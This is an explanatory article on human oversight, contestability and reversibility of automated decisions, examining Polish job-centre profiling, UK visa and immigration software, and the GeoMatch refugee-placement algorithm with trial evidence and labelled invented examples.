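# Human oversight and reversibility of high-stakes automated decisions

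## What makes an automated output binding, and what makes a decision reversible

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make decisions about people, or to prepare decisions that an official or professional then makes. Public bodies and companies use it when deciding who receives a benefit, visa, loan, job interview or particular treatment. Some of this software learns patterns from past cases, and some only applies rules that a programmer wrote. All of it makes mistakes, so lawmakers and organisations usually ask for human oversight, in which a person monitors and evaluates the system's output and can intervene. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how the EU's institutions handle personal data, warned in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that adding a person to the process does not in itself improve outcomes.

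How much a mistake harms a person depends largely on what that person can do about it, and when. A patient can decline an operation when her doctor reports that a program suggests it. If an agency stops a claimant's benefit because of a computer match, the claimant can't decline but can appeal, and goes without the money until someone hears the appeal.

### The operator and the affected person

The word "user" can refer to either the operator or the affected person. The operator is the official, clinician, analyst or other person who uses a system's output to make a decision. The affected person is the one the decision is about. Occasionally they are the same person, as when someone asks a chatbot whether to accept a job, but in public administration and lending they rarely are.

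A recommendation is an output that takes effect only if someone with real freedom to refuse accepts it. A binding decision takes effect on the affected person without that person's consent, whether a machine or an operator issued it. One output can therefore be both. For example, a score that advises a caseworker to reject a claim is a recommendation to the caseworker, but once the caseworker accepts it, the decision is binding on the claimant, even though the caseworker was free to refuse.

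An operator overrides a system by departing from its recommendation, usually before the decision takes effect. The affected person can only contest the decision afterward, through a complaint, a request for human review, an appeal or a court case. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) describes contestation as a backward-looking ability because it concerns a decision that already exists, and ties it to information that a layperson can use to demand revocation. That information can be harder to get when an official decides with a program's advice than when the program decides alone, because the claimant needs to know what the official made of the advice as well as what the program did.

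Contestation also differs from what computer scientists call recourse, the ability to get a better result by changing something about oneself. A loan applicant has recourse if they learn that a higher income would have secured the loan, and grounds for contestation if they learn that the lender counted someone else's debts as theirs. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) describes the two as counterparts and finds that researchers have worked out recourse in far more detail.

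### How advice becomes binding in practice

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a scoring program to sort unemployed people into three groups, called profiles, which determined what help each person could apply for. The program used 24 data points, including age, gender, disability and interview answers. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, about 30% of jobseekers were assigned the third profile, for which job centres had little to offer. Clerks made the final decision on every profile, but had to justify it only when they departed from the program's advice. They corrected fewer than 4% of profiles, and just under 1% according to early statistics.

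The program was formally advisory, but its output decided the outcome for most jobseekers. AlgorithmWatch reported that clerks mostly lacked the time to consider each case and feared repercussions if a supervisor later questioned an override. EDPS adds that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. The law that introduced profiling gave jobseekers no right to challenge the result or to demand that a person intervene, although many complained through general administrative law.

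An output that is formally advice but almost always followed is de facto binding. The EDPS calls this "quasi-automation" and recommends that organisations treat a system as if it operated on its own when operators rely heavily on its advice. Workload, fear of consequences and targets are among the causes. In Australia's automated welfare-debt scheme, management rewarded the volume of notices over their accuracy. Paperwork can have a similar effect. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examined Avola, a decision-support tool for benefits caseworkers. Avola's entry in a public register of algorithms stresses that the caseworker decides, but one participant in the study pointed out that the register could not show the conditions of that decision. A caseworker who disagrees with Avola may be short of time, and may have to write a report for quality-assurance staff who check whether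 the deviation was justified. This is one participant's account of likely pressures, not a measurement, but it matches what happened in Poland.

A further cause is automation bias, the operator's tendency to follow an automated output without checking it against other evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms: people overlook a problem because the system did not flag it, and people act on the system's advice when it is wrong. The report finds evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and notes that the size of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how far people are held accountable for the result.

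A low override rate does not prove automation bias. A program that was right in 97 cases out of 100 should be overridden about as rarely as the Polish one was. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that when a person's first judgement matches the advice, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the advice. Researchers therefore record the first judgement before they show the advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) takes a measure from earlier work that counts the cases in which a person abandons a correct first answer for the system's wrong one. It also finds that the evidence on time pressure is mixed and that the effect may depend on the task.

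The Polish figures therefore don't show how many clerks trusted the program too much and how many doubted it but had no time to act. *How Context Matters*, a study of the same system, looked beyond the limits of human attention and found that policy, organisation, professionalism and technology all shaped what the clerks did. These factors affect which remedies will work; for example, a training course on automation bias will not help a clerk whose manager forbids overrides.

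Meaningful human involvement is review by someone with the authority, competence, information and time to change the outcome. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that an operator who must click "approve" on every case, and does so without judging any of them, is part of the process but does not oversee it. This difference has legal consequences under EU data protection law, but the law lets the organisation choose the reviewer. Levitina (2024) observes in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* that affected people must rely on whatever human decision-making they get and have no influence over its quality.

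### What the software does before an official decides

Palmiotto (2024), in *When Is a Decision Automated?*, studied migration and asylum authorities in Europe and found that software can do a great deal of harm without making the final decision. Authorities often respond to criticism of a system by pointing out that it does not make that decision. Palmiotto's taxonomy includes solely automated decisions, in which nobody takes a meaningful part, and three categories for software that works alongside a human decision-maker: automated triage, automated suspicion and automated evidence.

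Migration authorities let software decide alone only when it approves an application. Norway's immigration directorate, for instance, automatically approves some applications for family immigration and citizenship and passes the others to a caseworker. Applicants have little reason to contest an approval, so disputes arise over the other applications.

Automated triage sorts cases and routes them accordingly. After Brexit, the United Kingdom received more than 7.2 million applications from European residents who wanted to stay, and software assigned them to caseworkers by complexity. The European Commission considers such tools low risk, reasoning that an official who received an unsuitable case would redirect it. Palmiotto counters that a hospital patient labelled green instead of red may be seriously harmed before anyone notices. The Commission's argument holds only if someone spots the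 mistake early and nothing important happens in the meantime.

Some automated systems flag people for investigation. Since 2019 the UK Home Office has used a tool to find sham marriages by rating couples who register to marry. A high-risk rating could lead to interviews and house visits, or to a delay of up to seventy days before the wedding. An officer formally decides whether to investigate, but the rating is the reason to do so.

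Automated evidence helps to prove a fact that the decision depends on. Germany's immigration authority runs recordings of asylum seekers' speech through a program that estimates their dialect, and adds the result (for example, 60% Levantine Arabic and 20% Gulf Arabic) to the case file. The official weighs it with the other evidence. But if the estimate is wrong and contradicts what the applicant said about where they come from, the official may also doubt the rest of their account.

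A single system can fall into more than one category. The Home Office's rating of a couple remains available to the caseworker who later handles an application for permanent residence, so a rating that first raised suspicion can later be used as evidence. Palmiotto therefore classifies a system by its actual use: whether the outcome is a decision with significant effects, what part a human plays in that outcome, what the human does with the output, and which rights are at stake. The taxonomy comes from a single sector, and Palmiotto invites specialists in other fields to test it. It identifies where software enters the process but doesn't measure how much the software influences the decision. An official may treat a dialect estimate as decisive or hardly read it. In either case the applicant cannot refuse the output, and with triage may never learn that there was one.

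### The person whom oversight research leaves out

Much of the research on oversight asks whether the operator remains in control. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) argues that the focus should be on the person subject to the decision. Even if a judge or caseworker uses software judiciously, that person may have no room to understand, question or reshape the decision.

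The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit uses "opting" for a big decision that changes the person who makes it, that is often impossible to reverse, and that the person makes knowing what life they are giving up. Its opposite here is drifting, in which inertia or the momentum of a procedure carries someone into a future. Ji argues that AI systems can make drifting look like opting. When the system has already ranked the paths, or described one as realistic and another as risky, a person who then accepts, complies or fails to appeal seems to have chosen.

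"Real freedom to refuse" a recommendation requires both the right to say no and the resources to use that right. Someone with savings, a supportive family and access to professional advice can treat a recommendation as one opinion among several. Ji argues that for someone with none of these, the same recommendation may dominate how they see their future.

Ji's paper is a philosophical argument without measurements, and its main examples are careers and vocations, where people consult an AI system about their own lives. A claimant who receives a refusal letter, by contrast, knows she did not choose the refusal. The complaint about existing research is stronger, though it has exceptions. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2025) examines how the make-up of the human decision-makers changes whether affected people see a decision as fair. But their views on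 fairness do not show whether they can do anything about the decision.

### Reversibility and severity

A decision is formally reversible if the rules allow someone to cancel or replace it. Asha Ali Barre and Alia Musa Hosh, two sisters who fled Somalia, received refugee status in Canada but lost it two years later, when the authorities concluded that they were really Kenyan. The main evidence was a photo comparison by facial recognition software. The rules allowed the sisters to challenge the decision in the Federal Court, and they succeeded in 2022, when the court found it unreasonable and procedurally unfair.

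Practical reversibility means that cancelling the decision puts the affected person back where they would have been. Many decisions that pass the formal test fail this one. The Home Office accused tens of thousands of students of cheating in an English test, based on an automated voice recognition system. It cancelled visas and detained and deported some of the students, as Palmiotto recounts. Audits and experts later found many errors in the system, and a tribunal concluded that the system's evidence deserved no weight. Even if that finding clears a student's name, the student has still lost the years since and any course they had to abandon.

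Ji lists the losses that remain after a decision is cancelled: time, other opportunities, confidence, relationships, standing with institutions, and the ability to return to a path that was once open. Under Ji's proposed remedy, "counterfactual reparation", institutions would keep records of the assumptions behind their recommendations, let people revisit decisions, and help them re-enter the paths they lost. This goes well beyond a normal appeal, in which the appeal body replaces the decision and leaves the person to deal with the remaining losses.

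Severity is how much the affected person loses if the decision is wrong, including losses while the decision stands. A decision's reversibility does not determine its severity. If a council wrongly refuses a parking permit and allows no appeal, the mistake is irreversible but fairly mild. A week of wrongful detention is grave even if it ends with a release order and an apology.

Delay can cause harm by itself. A couple whose wedding the Home Office holds up for seventy days may never receive a refusal, and so may have no final decision to overturn. EDPS gives the example of a system that selects people for arrest and search. An officer reviews the match and releases the suspect, so oversight has worked, but the arrest has still happened. One legal answer to delay is suspensive effect, which bars the authority from carrying out a decision while a challenge to it is pending. It protects people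 best against decisions that take something away, such as a deportation or a debt. It does much less for someone refused something new, such as a visa, because suspending the refusal does not grant the application.

### An invented example with 10,000 outputs

This example uses invented figures. A system produces 10,000 outputs, each about a different person, and 500 of them are wrong.

Suppose 500 automated outputs are wrong, each affecting a different person. If the outputs are recommendations that these people can freely refuse, and they recognise and refuse 60% of them, 200 wrong outputs stand. If the outputs are binding, and 10% of the people appeal and 80% of those appeals succeed, 40 outputs are corrected and 460 stand. The 40 people who win their appeals still live with the wrong decision until the appeal is decided.

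Refusal leaves 260 fewer wrong outputs standing, but only because people in this example are good at recognising errors. Few patients can read a scan, and few borrowers can check a credit model. If people recognised only 5% of the wrong outputs, 475 would stand, more than under the binding system. The two systems would leave the same number standing if people recognised 8%, because the binding system's 10% appeal rate and 80% success rate together correct 8% of the errors.

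People also turn down good advice. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) concludes from experiments on AI advice that a test of how well people catch errors must also measure how well they leave correct output alone. This example has 9,500 correct outputs and 500 wrong ones. If people refuse 2% of the correct outputs, they lose 190 good results, and the total number of bad results rises from 200 to 390. At 5%, the total reaches 675. Refusal loses its advantage once people reject about 2.7% of the correct outputs (260 divided by 9,500).

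| What changes from the starting case | Bad results if people can refuse | Bad results if outputs bind |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 200 | 460 |
| People recognise 5% of errors, not 60% | 475 | 460 |
| People also refuse 2% of correct outputs | 390 | 460 |
| People also refuse 5% of correct outputs | 675 | 460 |
| 80% of those wronged appeal, not 10% | 200 | 180 |

The table counts every bad result equally, which is seldom right. If letting a wrong output stand does five times as much harm as rejecting a correct one, people could reject nearly 14% of correct outputs before the binding system became less harmful. The table also counts a late correction as a full one. If each of the 40 successful appellants never recovers half of what they lost, the binding system's total is closer to 480 than to 460. The last row has the same problem, because the binding system's 20-case lead there depends on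 320 late corrections.

Some outputs cannot sensibly be left to the affected person. People who owe a tax debt have as much reason to refuse the bill as people who don't, so refusals would no longer show which outputs were wrong. For decisions like these, the useful comparison is between binding systems with better and worse checks. To match the refusal case, in which 200 errors stand, operators would have to catch about 283 of the 500 errors, or 57%, before they took effect. With the original appeal figures, appeals would then correct about 17 of the remaining 217. Operators would also have to avoid overriding many of the 9,500 correct outputs.

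## Placing immigrants and refugees with the GeoMatch algorithm

GeoMatch is a program that predicts how well an immigrant would do in each region of a country and suggests where that person should live. The Immigration Policy Lab, a research group at Stanford University and ETH Zurich, developed it. In Canada the suggestions go to skilled immigrants, who can ignore them. In Switzerland, the United States and the Netherlands they go to the staff who place refugees, and the refugees have little or no say. The four versions differ in detail but share a method, so they allow a fairly direct comparison between advice that a person can refuse and a placement that binds them. Officials decide separately, without GeoMatch, whether a person may stay in the country.

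A bad placement can keep a refugee out of work for years. Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial*, cite earlier Swiss research on the border between the country's French-speaking and German-speaking areas. Placing refugees on the side that matched their language more than doubled their employment over the first five years.

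### How the program arrives at a region

GeoMatch uses government records of who earlier arrivals were, where they went and whether they found work. It builds a separate statistical model for each region from these records. Each model is a series of decision trees, and each new tree corrects some of the previous trees' errors. When someone new arrives, the program runs that person's details through all the models and gets one prediction per region. Switzerland has 26 cantons, so the program makes 26 predictions for each refugee there.

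The Swiss models used only seven details: gender, age at arrival, marital status, family size, date of arrival, nationality and native language. The Swiss register does not record education, occupation, work history or knowledge of the local language.

Families move together, so the program has to combine its predictions for the adults. The Swiss authority asked for the average. The Dutch version instead estimates the chance that at least one family member finds work (Alajak, Burnazoglu and colleagues, *GeoMatch/MisMatch*, 2026). The two rules can favour different regions. For example, a hypothetical couple might have chances of finding work of 50% and zero in one region, and 30% and 25% in another. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one of them finds work is 50% in the first region and 47.5% in the second (1 − 0.70 × 0.75), so the Dutch rule picks the first,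 where one partner has no prospect of a job. The averages are 25% and 27.5%, so the Swiss rule picks the second.

The last step is to assign people to regions. Governments usually spread refugees by quota, so the program can't send everyone to their best region. Switzerland divides cases among cantons roughly by population and balances several nationality groups separately. Zurich receives 17.9% of cases and the smallest canton 0.2%. Within those limits, GeoMatch looks for the assignment with the highest total predicted employment.

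GeoMatch has to make recommendations one case at a time, before it is known who will arrive next, so it simulates future arrivals from past ones. It then recommends the available canton where assigning the current case would least disrupt the places it predicts later refugees will need.

### A better total and a worse region

Suppose two refugees, Amal and Basir, need placing, and two regions have one place each. The figures are invented chances of finding work.

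| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Amal | 60% | 50% |
| Basir | 50% | 10% |

Both would have a better chance of a job in North. If Amal goes there and Basir goes to South, the expected number of jobs is 0.7. If they swap, it is 1.0. A program that maximises the total sends Amal to South, even though her chance is ten percentage points lower there, because Basir's would be forty points lower.

A coin toss between the two allocations, which is close to what Switzerland did before GeoMatch, would give Amal an average chance of 55% and Basir 30%. Under the program each has 50%. This raises the average from 42.5% to 50% but leaves Amal five points worse off than with the coin toss. Someone who did not know whether they would be Amal or Basir would have good reason to choose the program, but Amal has good reason to refuse it once she knows. If she can refuse and take the place in North, the total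 falls back to 0.7.

Quotas therefore make it hard to achieve the best total outcome while leaving people free to refuse. Binding placements only have to be good on average, but people will turn down a recommendation that isn't good for them.

The problem is worse when later arrivals are uncertain. Suppose Amal arrives first, and the next person will either resemble Basir or have a 40% chance in both regions. Sending Amal South lowers her chance by ten points, but it raises the next person's by forty if that person resembles Basir. The program therefore sends her South whenever it estimates the probability of such an arrival at more than 25%. At 30%, seven times out of ten she loses ten points and nobody gains anything. An officer who sees only "South" can't tell whether South is better for Amal or the program is saving North for someone else.

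### Who can turn a suggestion down

Canada admits many skilled workers through Express Entry, which ranks candidates by points. The immigration department is testing GeoMatch with a limited number of these candidates, whom it emails a few weeks after inviting them to apply for permanent residence. According to the Immigration Policy Lab's *Location matters*, candidates say how much they care about factors such as climate, community size, public transport and earnings, then receive several recommended regions outside Quebec, which selects its own immigrants. Using the tool is optional and does not affect the application, and candidates do not have to live in any of the regions it recommends.

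Here the operator is also the affected person. *Leveraging the Power of Place* (Ferwerda, Adams-Cohen and colleagues, 2020) sets out the original design, which removes the places that a user finds unacceptable and ranks the rest by that user's own predicted earnings. Nobody in Amal's position has to take South for Basir's sake. The Canadian government wants fewer newcomers to settle in a handful of large cities, and the simulations showed a mild shift away from them. But a candidate who wants to live in Toronto can ignore the list and would lose, at most, some income.

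Ferwerda and colleagues cite research that found that more than 80% of recent economic immigrants to Canada still lived in their arrival city after ten years. This suggests that a person who chooses badly at the start may live with the choice for a long time. However, the figure does not measure how hard it is to leave, since many presumably stayed because they liked the city.

Switzerland's State Secretariat for Migration assigns people to cantons based on their files, without speaking to them. It ignores their preferences apart from narrow legal exceptions, such as close family ties and health needs. With GeoMatch, a placement officer sees one recommended canton and can accept or override it, but the refugee can't. The law also restricts later moves between cantons. Among the trial cases that did not receive GeoMatch's recommendation, only 5.4% had a family member living outside the first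 canton at any point in three years.

In the United States, the resettlement agency Global Refuge began piloting GeoMatch in 2023 to choose which of its local affiliates should receive each refugee. The aim is for refugees to be employed 90 days after arrival (Strasser Ceballos and Kern, 2025, *Location matching on shaky grounds*). Stanford University presents the tool as an aid to placement officers, who are free to reject its recommendations. Refugees can legally move after placement, but it is less clear how much support they lose if they do.

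The Dutch procedure has more steps. The state uses a population-based formula to set how many permit holders each municipality must house. According to a written answer to parliament in Officiële bekendmakingen, the government's official publications, the reception agency (COA) decides which municipality is responsible for each person within those quotas. COA uses GeoMatch when it chooses one of 35 labour market regions for a refugee. An employee interviews the refugee and then receives three suggestions from the program. The employee can add up to three more, and a separate decision-maker picks one region from the combined list. The refugee has no direct input into that choice.

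| Country | Who can reject the suggestion | What they see | Moving later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | The immigrant | Several regions that fit their stated preferences and predicted earnings | No placement to undo, though most stay where they first settle |
| Switzerland | A placement officer | One canton | Legally restricted and rare |
| United States | Resettlement agency staff | A recommended local affiliate | Legally possible, at uncertain cost |
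| Netherlands | An employee, who can add alternatives, and a separate decision-maker | Three regions, without the criteria behind them | About 20% of refugees relocate, in a country short of housing |

COA describes a larger role for the refugee than the table suggests. In the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Promising Link with GeoMatch* (2024), it states that the employee considers the person's social network and where they would like to live. This is compatible with Alajak and colleagues' description, because the refugee can express a wish in the interview and the employee can put it on the list, but neither can make the decision-maker follow it.

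### From simulated gains to measured ones

The Lab introduced GeoMatch in a 2018 paper in *Science*. Its main result was a predicted increase in refugee employment of roughly 40–70% on average, a figure that Migration Data Portal's *GeoMatch* repeats. The figure came from a backtest, a simulation on historical records. The researchers took refugees who had already arrived, calculated where the program would have sent them, and used a model to predict how many would have found work there. For Switzerland, the backtest predicted a rise in employment from 15% to 26%.

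Backtests of this kind can show gains where there are none. Suppose a refugee's true chance of finding work is 30% in every region, and the model's predictions miss by up to five points in either direction. The program picks the region with the highest prediction, say 35%. If researchers then judge the result with the same predictions, they will report a false five-point gain. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) tested for it with artificial data that resembled the American refugee setting but was built so that no placement policy could change the employment rate. Every model-based evaluation showed an improvement, even when the underlying models were accurate and well calibrated.

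In May 2026, the developers rechecked the American estimates in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, 2026). They used methods that draw on the real outcomes of refugees who happened to go where the program would have sent them. The estimates stayed similar in size and were statistically significant in most versions. This answers part of the objection, but the estimates still concern a policy that nobody had carried out.

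In the Swiss trial, from January 2020 to June 2023, a computer randomly gave each eligible refugee case one of two kinds of recommendation. Half were recommended the canton that GeoMatch chose. The other half were recommended a canton drawn at random from the available places, which approximated the normal procedure. Each half had its own identical set of quotas, so GeoMatch could change who went to each canton but could not send more people to cantons with plenty of jobs. Neither the officers nor the refugees knew which kind of recommendation a case had received.

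Among the first 2,000 cases with complete records, adults in the comparison group worked in 22.3% of their first 36 months. GeoMatch raised this by 2.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval from just above zero to 4.3 points). The effect grew with time. In the 36th month, 47.7% of comparison cases had at least one adult in work, and GeoMatch raised that share by 5.2 points.

The program made no detectable difference to people placed in 2020 and 2021, when the pandemic closed many of the restaurants and hotels where refugees often find their first jobs. For those placed in 2022 and 2023, the three-year gain was 3.9 points. The researchers warned in advance that the pandemic might weaken the predictions. But they had not planned this comparison by year, so it deserves less confidence than the overall result.

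The trial is the best evidence on any version of GeoMatch, but the people who ran it also built the tool. When they counted individual adults rather than whole cases, the three-year gain was 1.95 points and the interval narrowly included zero. They use that estimate to calculate fiscal benefits of about 27 francs for each franc of operating cost, so the ratio is uncertain too. It also excludes development costs.

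In the trial, GeoMatch raised individual employment in the 36th month by 4.6 points, compared with the eleven points its developers first predicted from the backtest. The relative gain was roughly 10% rather than 73%, mainly because refugees in the trial were about three times as likely as those in the backtest to have work without the algorithm. The trial also applied nationality quotas that the backtest had ignored, which stopped the program from, for instance, sending more French speakers to French-speaking cantons. For the 2022 and 2023 cases, the models predicted a gain of 3.0 points under the actual rules and the measured gain was 3.9, so the winner's curse does not seem to have inflated those later predictions.

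These figures don't show whether anyone was in Amal's position. Bansak and colleagues compared the whole range of outcomes in the two groups and found that the GeoMatch group did at least as well across almost all of it. They argue that a refugee who knew nothing of their own circumstances would have reason to prefer GeoMatch, but acknowledge that such a comparison can't identify individual gains or losses. In the example, the results could follow this same pattern even if Amal were worse off under the program than under the coin toss.

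The choice of goal also affects the people being placed. Strasser Ceballos and Kern simulated GeoMatch with German survey data, first maximising employment and then social integration, which they measured by how often people took part in social activities. Maximising employment nearly doubled the employment rate but raised the social measure by only 14%, compared with 56% when they maximised social integration. These gains are simulated too, and probably optimistic, but they show that the best region depends on what the agency wants to improve. Refugees placed by the agency have no say in that choice. Two German pilots, Match'In and Re:Match, instead ask refugees who volunteer what they need and want, then look for municipalities that fit.

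### How often people followed the advice

Swiss officers placed 96.5% of GeoMatch cases in the canton recommended on their screen, and 97.3% of cases for which that canton was drawn at random. By the definition used here, the recommendation was de facto binding, and would have been whatever method had produced it.

This is weak evidence of automation bias because the officers had little reason to object. Only people who could legally go to any canton were eligible for the trial, and the files did not show who spoke French or had worked as a cook. When officers did override the program, they used information it lacked, and their written explanations often cited family ties or medical needs.

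Officers could not correct GeoMatch's predictions. The trial's figures imply that they followed about 98% of its recommendations in 2020 and 2021, when doing so had no measurable benefit for refugees, and just under 96% in the next two years, when it did have one. No officer could have seen from a single file whether the recommendations were helping, because a placement's outcome isn't known for three years. Finding this kind of fault requires someone who compares predictions with results across many cases and can suspend the program if the two stop matching.

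The Canadian pilot could show what people do with the same sort of advice when they are free to refuse it. In June 2025, CIC News' *Major changes announced in IRCC's 2025-2026 Departmental Plan* reported that the department was still testing the tool. The Lab's description of the pilot does not give the number of candidates who used the tool or settled where it suggested. In September 2026, Bansak and colleagues wrote that all published estimates of the method's benefits before their trial came from backtests. Ferwerda and colleagues expected candidates' use of the tool to depend on how sure they already were about their destination, which is plausible but untested. If few candidates followed the tool's suggestions, that would not mean it had failed, since someone with a sister in Halifax may be right to ignore a suggestion to live elsewhere.

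COA checks every month how many recommendations its staff follow, according to the Dutch Algorithm Register, but its entry doesn't give the results. Staff must record a reason only when they choose a region that the program did not suggest. Polish job centres had the same rule. The rule helps the agency learn from disagreements, but it also makes agreeing the quicker option for busy staff.

### The Dutch freedom-of-information study

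Alajak and colleagues worked with the investigative outlet Follow the Money to obtain 35 documents, most of them from COA. The documents include the developers' technical documentation, privacy assessments and an audit by the consultancy Deloitte. The researchers conclude that COA should reconsider using GeoMatch. They did not interview refugees or caseworkers, so their account shows how the system is supposed to work and what its designers knew, more than how it is used in practice.

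The researchers' strongest evidence concerns hidden criteria. The technical documentation contains charts of how much each characteristic influenced the predictions in each region. COA and the Lab agreed to withhold these charts from staff, arguing that attention to individual predictions would give an incomplete picture of what COA wanted to achieve. They were open about their purpose, which was a better overall result. But without the charts, an employee cannot see when the program has suggested South to someone who would do better in North. The researchers asked several times for the final list of variables and did not get it.

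Staff used to draft their own recommendation after the interview. Now they see the program's three suggestions first, so their judgement is harder to assess because there is no independent first recommendation to compare with the program's advice.

The study's evidence on demographic predictors is suggestive but incomplete. Age, date of assignment, country of origin, language, sex and marital status rank high in influence, while work experience in particular industries ranks low. Even around Eindhoven, a technology hub, experience in automation and IT had less than a fifth of the influence of age or marital status. The researchers infer that the program does not really match people by skill and may discriminate.

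Charts of this type show how much a variable contributes to a model's predictions overall, but not in which direction. The one for "male" therefore can't by itself establish the researchers' conclusion that the model favours men, although that is likely given who finds work. Few refugees have worked in IT, so IT experience could strongly affect the predictions for those few and still rank low. The difference between a person's predictions across regions decides their placement, and these charts don't show that either. A better test would be to remove the demographic variables and see whose placement changes, which Alajak and colleagues suggest for future research.

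Utrecht University's *COA uses algorithm to place status holders across the country* quotes a report warning COA that some variables clearly relate to ethnicity and create "a high risk of discrimination". COA states in the register that it uses data on ethnicity and religion only to check for bias. But it does use country of origin and mother tongue, and the consultancy Berenschot pointed out in its assessment that these can stand in for ethnicity. The researchers also found a footnote in which the Lab estimated annual savings of €5.3 million, or €4.5 million without sensitive predictors such as religion and ethnicity. They read this as proof that ethnic profiling is central to the business case, though about 85% of the projected savings would remain without those predictors.

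The Lab left people who moved to a second or third region out of the training data because it was unclear which region to credit for their later employment. About 20% of refugees in the Netherlands relocate, and they probably differ from those who stay. If a region receives 100 refugees, 50 find work, and 20 of the others leave to look elsewhere, excluding those 20 raises the region's apparent success rate from 50% to 62.5% (50 out of 80). The program would then send more people to a place that many had good reason to leave. The data would also exclude people who left for a better job, so the size of the error is unknown. Excluding everyone who moved also means that the program can't use relocation, the closest thing these refugees have to refusing a placement, to improve later placements.

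The study's broader criticism is that GeoMatch puts the total ahead of the individual and sends people with poor prospects to poor regions. To maximise the total, the algorithm compares how much each person would lose by going elsewhere. In the example above, Basir got the place in North despite having the lower chance there, because he had more to lose in South. One of the study's authors was therefore not quite right in telling Utrecht University that a refugee with even a slightly higher chance in a region gets the place there. The criticism would fit if Basir's chances were 20% in North and 15% in South. He would then lose only five points by going South and Amal would lose ten, so she would get North. People whose predicted chances are low everywhere tend to get whatever places are left. If those predictions are too low because earlier employers discriminated against people like them,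 they are harmed in a way the total does not measure.

The problems above make a placement hard to contest, because no one can show the refugee the calculation behind it. Staff can't explain suggestions they don't understand, and their work instructions give no clear guidance on telling refugees about the program. COA's website mentions that a computer system estimates the chance of work in different regions, but gives little detail and no way to opt out. Still, the statement on Utrecht University's page that human oversight "is eliminated altogether" goes further than the study, which describes an employee who can add three regions and a decision-maker who can choose them.

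COA's fullest public defence is its register entry, which predates the study by more than a year. The entry says that staff weigh personal wishes, that the agency checks for discrimination every month, and that it updates the program when new employment data appear. This answers some of the criticism in general terms, but the entry does not address the missing movers or the decision to withhold the charts. The developers defend the program by citing its results and the officer's final authority, which they stress again in the Swiss paper. But the Swiss trial reports no separate effects for women, who made up 16% of the adults, or for particular nationalities, so it can't settle the dispute about discrimination.

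The Swiss results don't support COA's main target, which is to raise employment in the first year by four percentage points, or about a third. In Switzerland the two groups had almost the same results during the first year, and the gain appeared later. The Dutch models use more data, including education and work history, and may do better. They also count a person as employed after a single day's work in twelve months, so the agency could meet its target without many people finding lasting jobs. J-PAL's *A Data-Driven Approach to Refugee Integration* describes plans for a randomised trial with COA, with wider use only if the evaluation succeeds. Utrecht University reports that COA already intends to expand the system, which could soon place thousands of people a year.

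## Asylum and visa decisions prepared by software in the United Kingdom

The Home Office, the ministry responsible for immigration in the United Kingdom, uses software when officials decide who may enter or stay in the country. GeoMatch is used at a later stage, to help officials choose where to send people who already have permission to stay. A Home Office official formally makes each decision, and the applicant cannot refuse the software's output. A mistake can make a visitor miss a wedding or send a refugee back to the police who tortured them.

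### The visa streaming tool

Until August 2020, a program called the streaming tool rated applications for UK entry visas red, amber or green. It had been in use since at least 2015, according to Euronews' *UK to stop using racist visa algorithm after legal challenge* (2020). The rating determined how closely a caseworker examined the application. As UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020) explains, caseworkers were supposed to spend more time on red applications, and if they approved one, they had to justify the decision to a more senior officer.

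The Home Office never revealed how the tool weighed its factors, but it admitted that nationality was one of them. It kept a list of "suspect" nationalities, and applicants with those nationalities automatically got a red rating. British equality law lets officials examine some nationalities more closely if a minister authorises it, and the Home Office relied on such an authorisation. The authorisation covered only closer examination, so the rating was not supposed to influence the decision itself.

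About 99.5% of applications rated green succeeded, compared with 48.59% of those rated red. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), a charity, and Foxglove, a legal non-profit, argued in a court challenge that a red rating led caseworkers to give unfavourable evidence more weight. They also cited a 2017 report in which the borders inspector called the system a "de facto decision-making tool". JCWI's barristers add, in Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020), that officials were more sceptical of red-rated applications and took longer to decide them.

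The gap in success rates does not by itself show that the ratings influenced caseworkers, because a tool that sorted applications accurately by risk would produce a gap even if caseworkers ignored the colours. Separating the two effects would require comparing similar applications with different ratings, or having caseworkers decide without seeing the rating. The figures do show that a green rating came close to a binding approval. A red rating was not close to a binding refusal, since officials still approved almost half of those applications.

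The tool's feedback loop was a more serious fault. A nationality could be added to the suspect list if it was associated with many "adverse events", which included visa refusals as well as overstays. Suppose applicants from two nationalities submit 1,000 equally good applications per nationality, one group is rated red and the other green, and the ratings alone cause the difference in success. At the rates above, the first group would receive about 514 refusals and the second about five. At the next review of the list, the first nationality would therefore have about a hundred times as many adverse events.

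The Home Office withdrew the tool from 7 August 2020, before a court could rule on it. It promised a redesigned process by the end of October and said that officials would disregard nationality in the meantime. According to Civil Service World's *Home Office halts use of visa algorithm after legal challenge*, the Home Office's lawyers wrote that the redesign did not mean it accepted the allegations. The withdrawal protected future applicants but did not in itself reopen refusals from the previous five years.

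### Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases

The public knows less about a newer tool, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which recommends action on migrants' cases. Chiusi (2026), in *Automated Discrimination*, a report for the digital rights charity Open Rights Group, describes it as an opaque system for prioritising and assessing cases. The Home Office released IPIC's business rules with parts blacked out. The Information Commissioner's Office, which rules on freedom-of-information disputes, agreed that the department could withhold those parts under an exemption that protects immigration controls.

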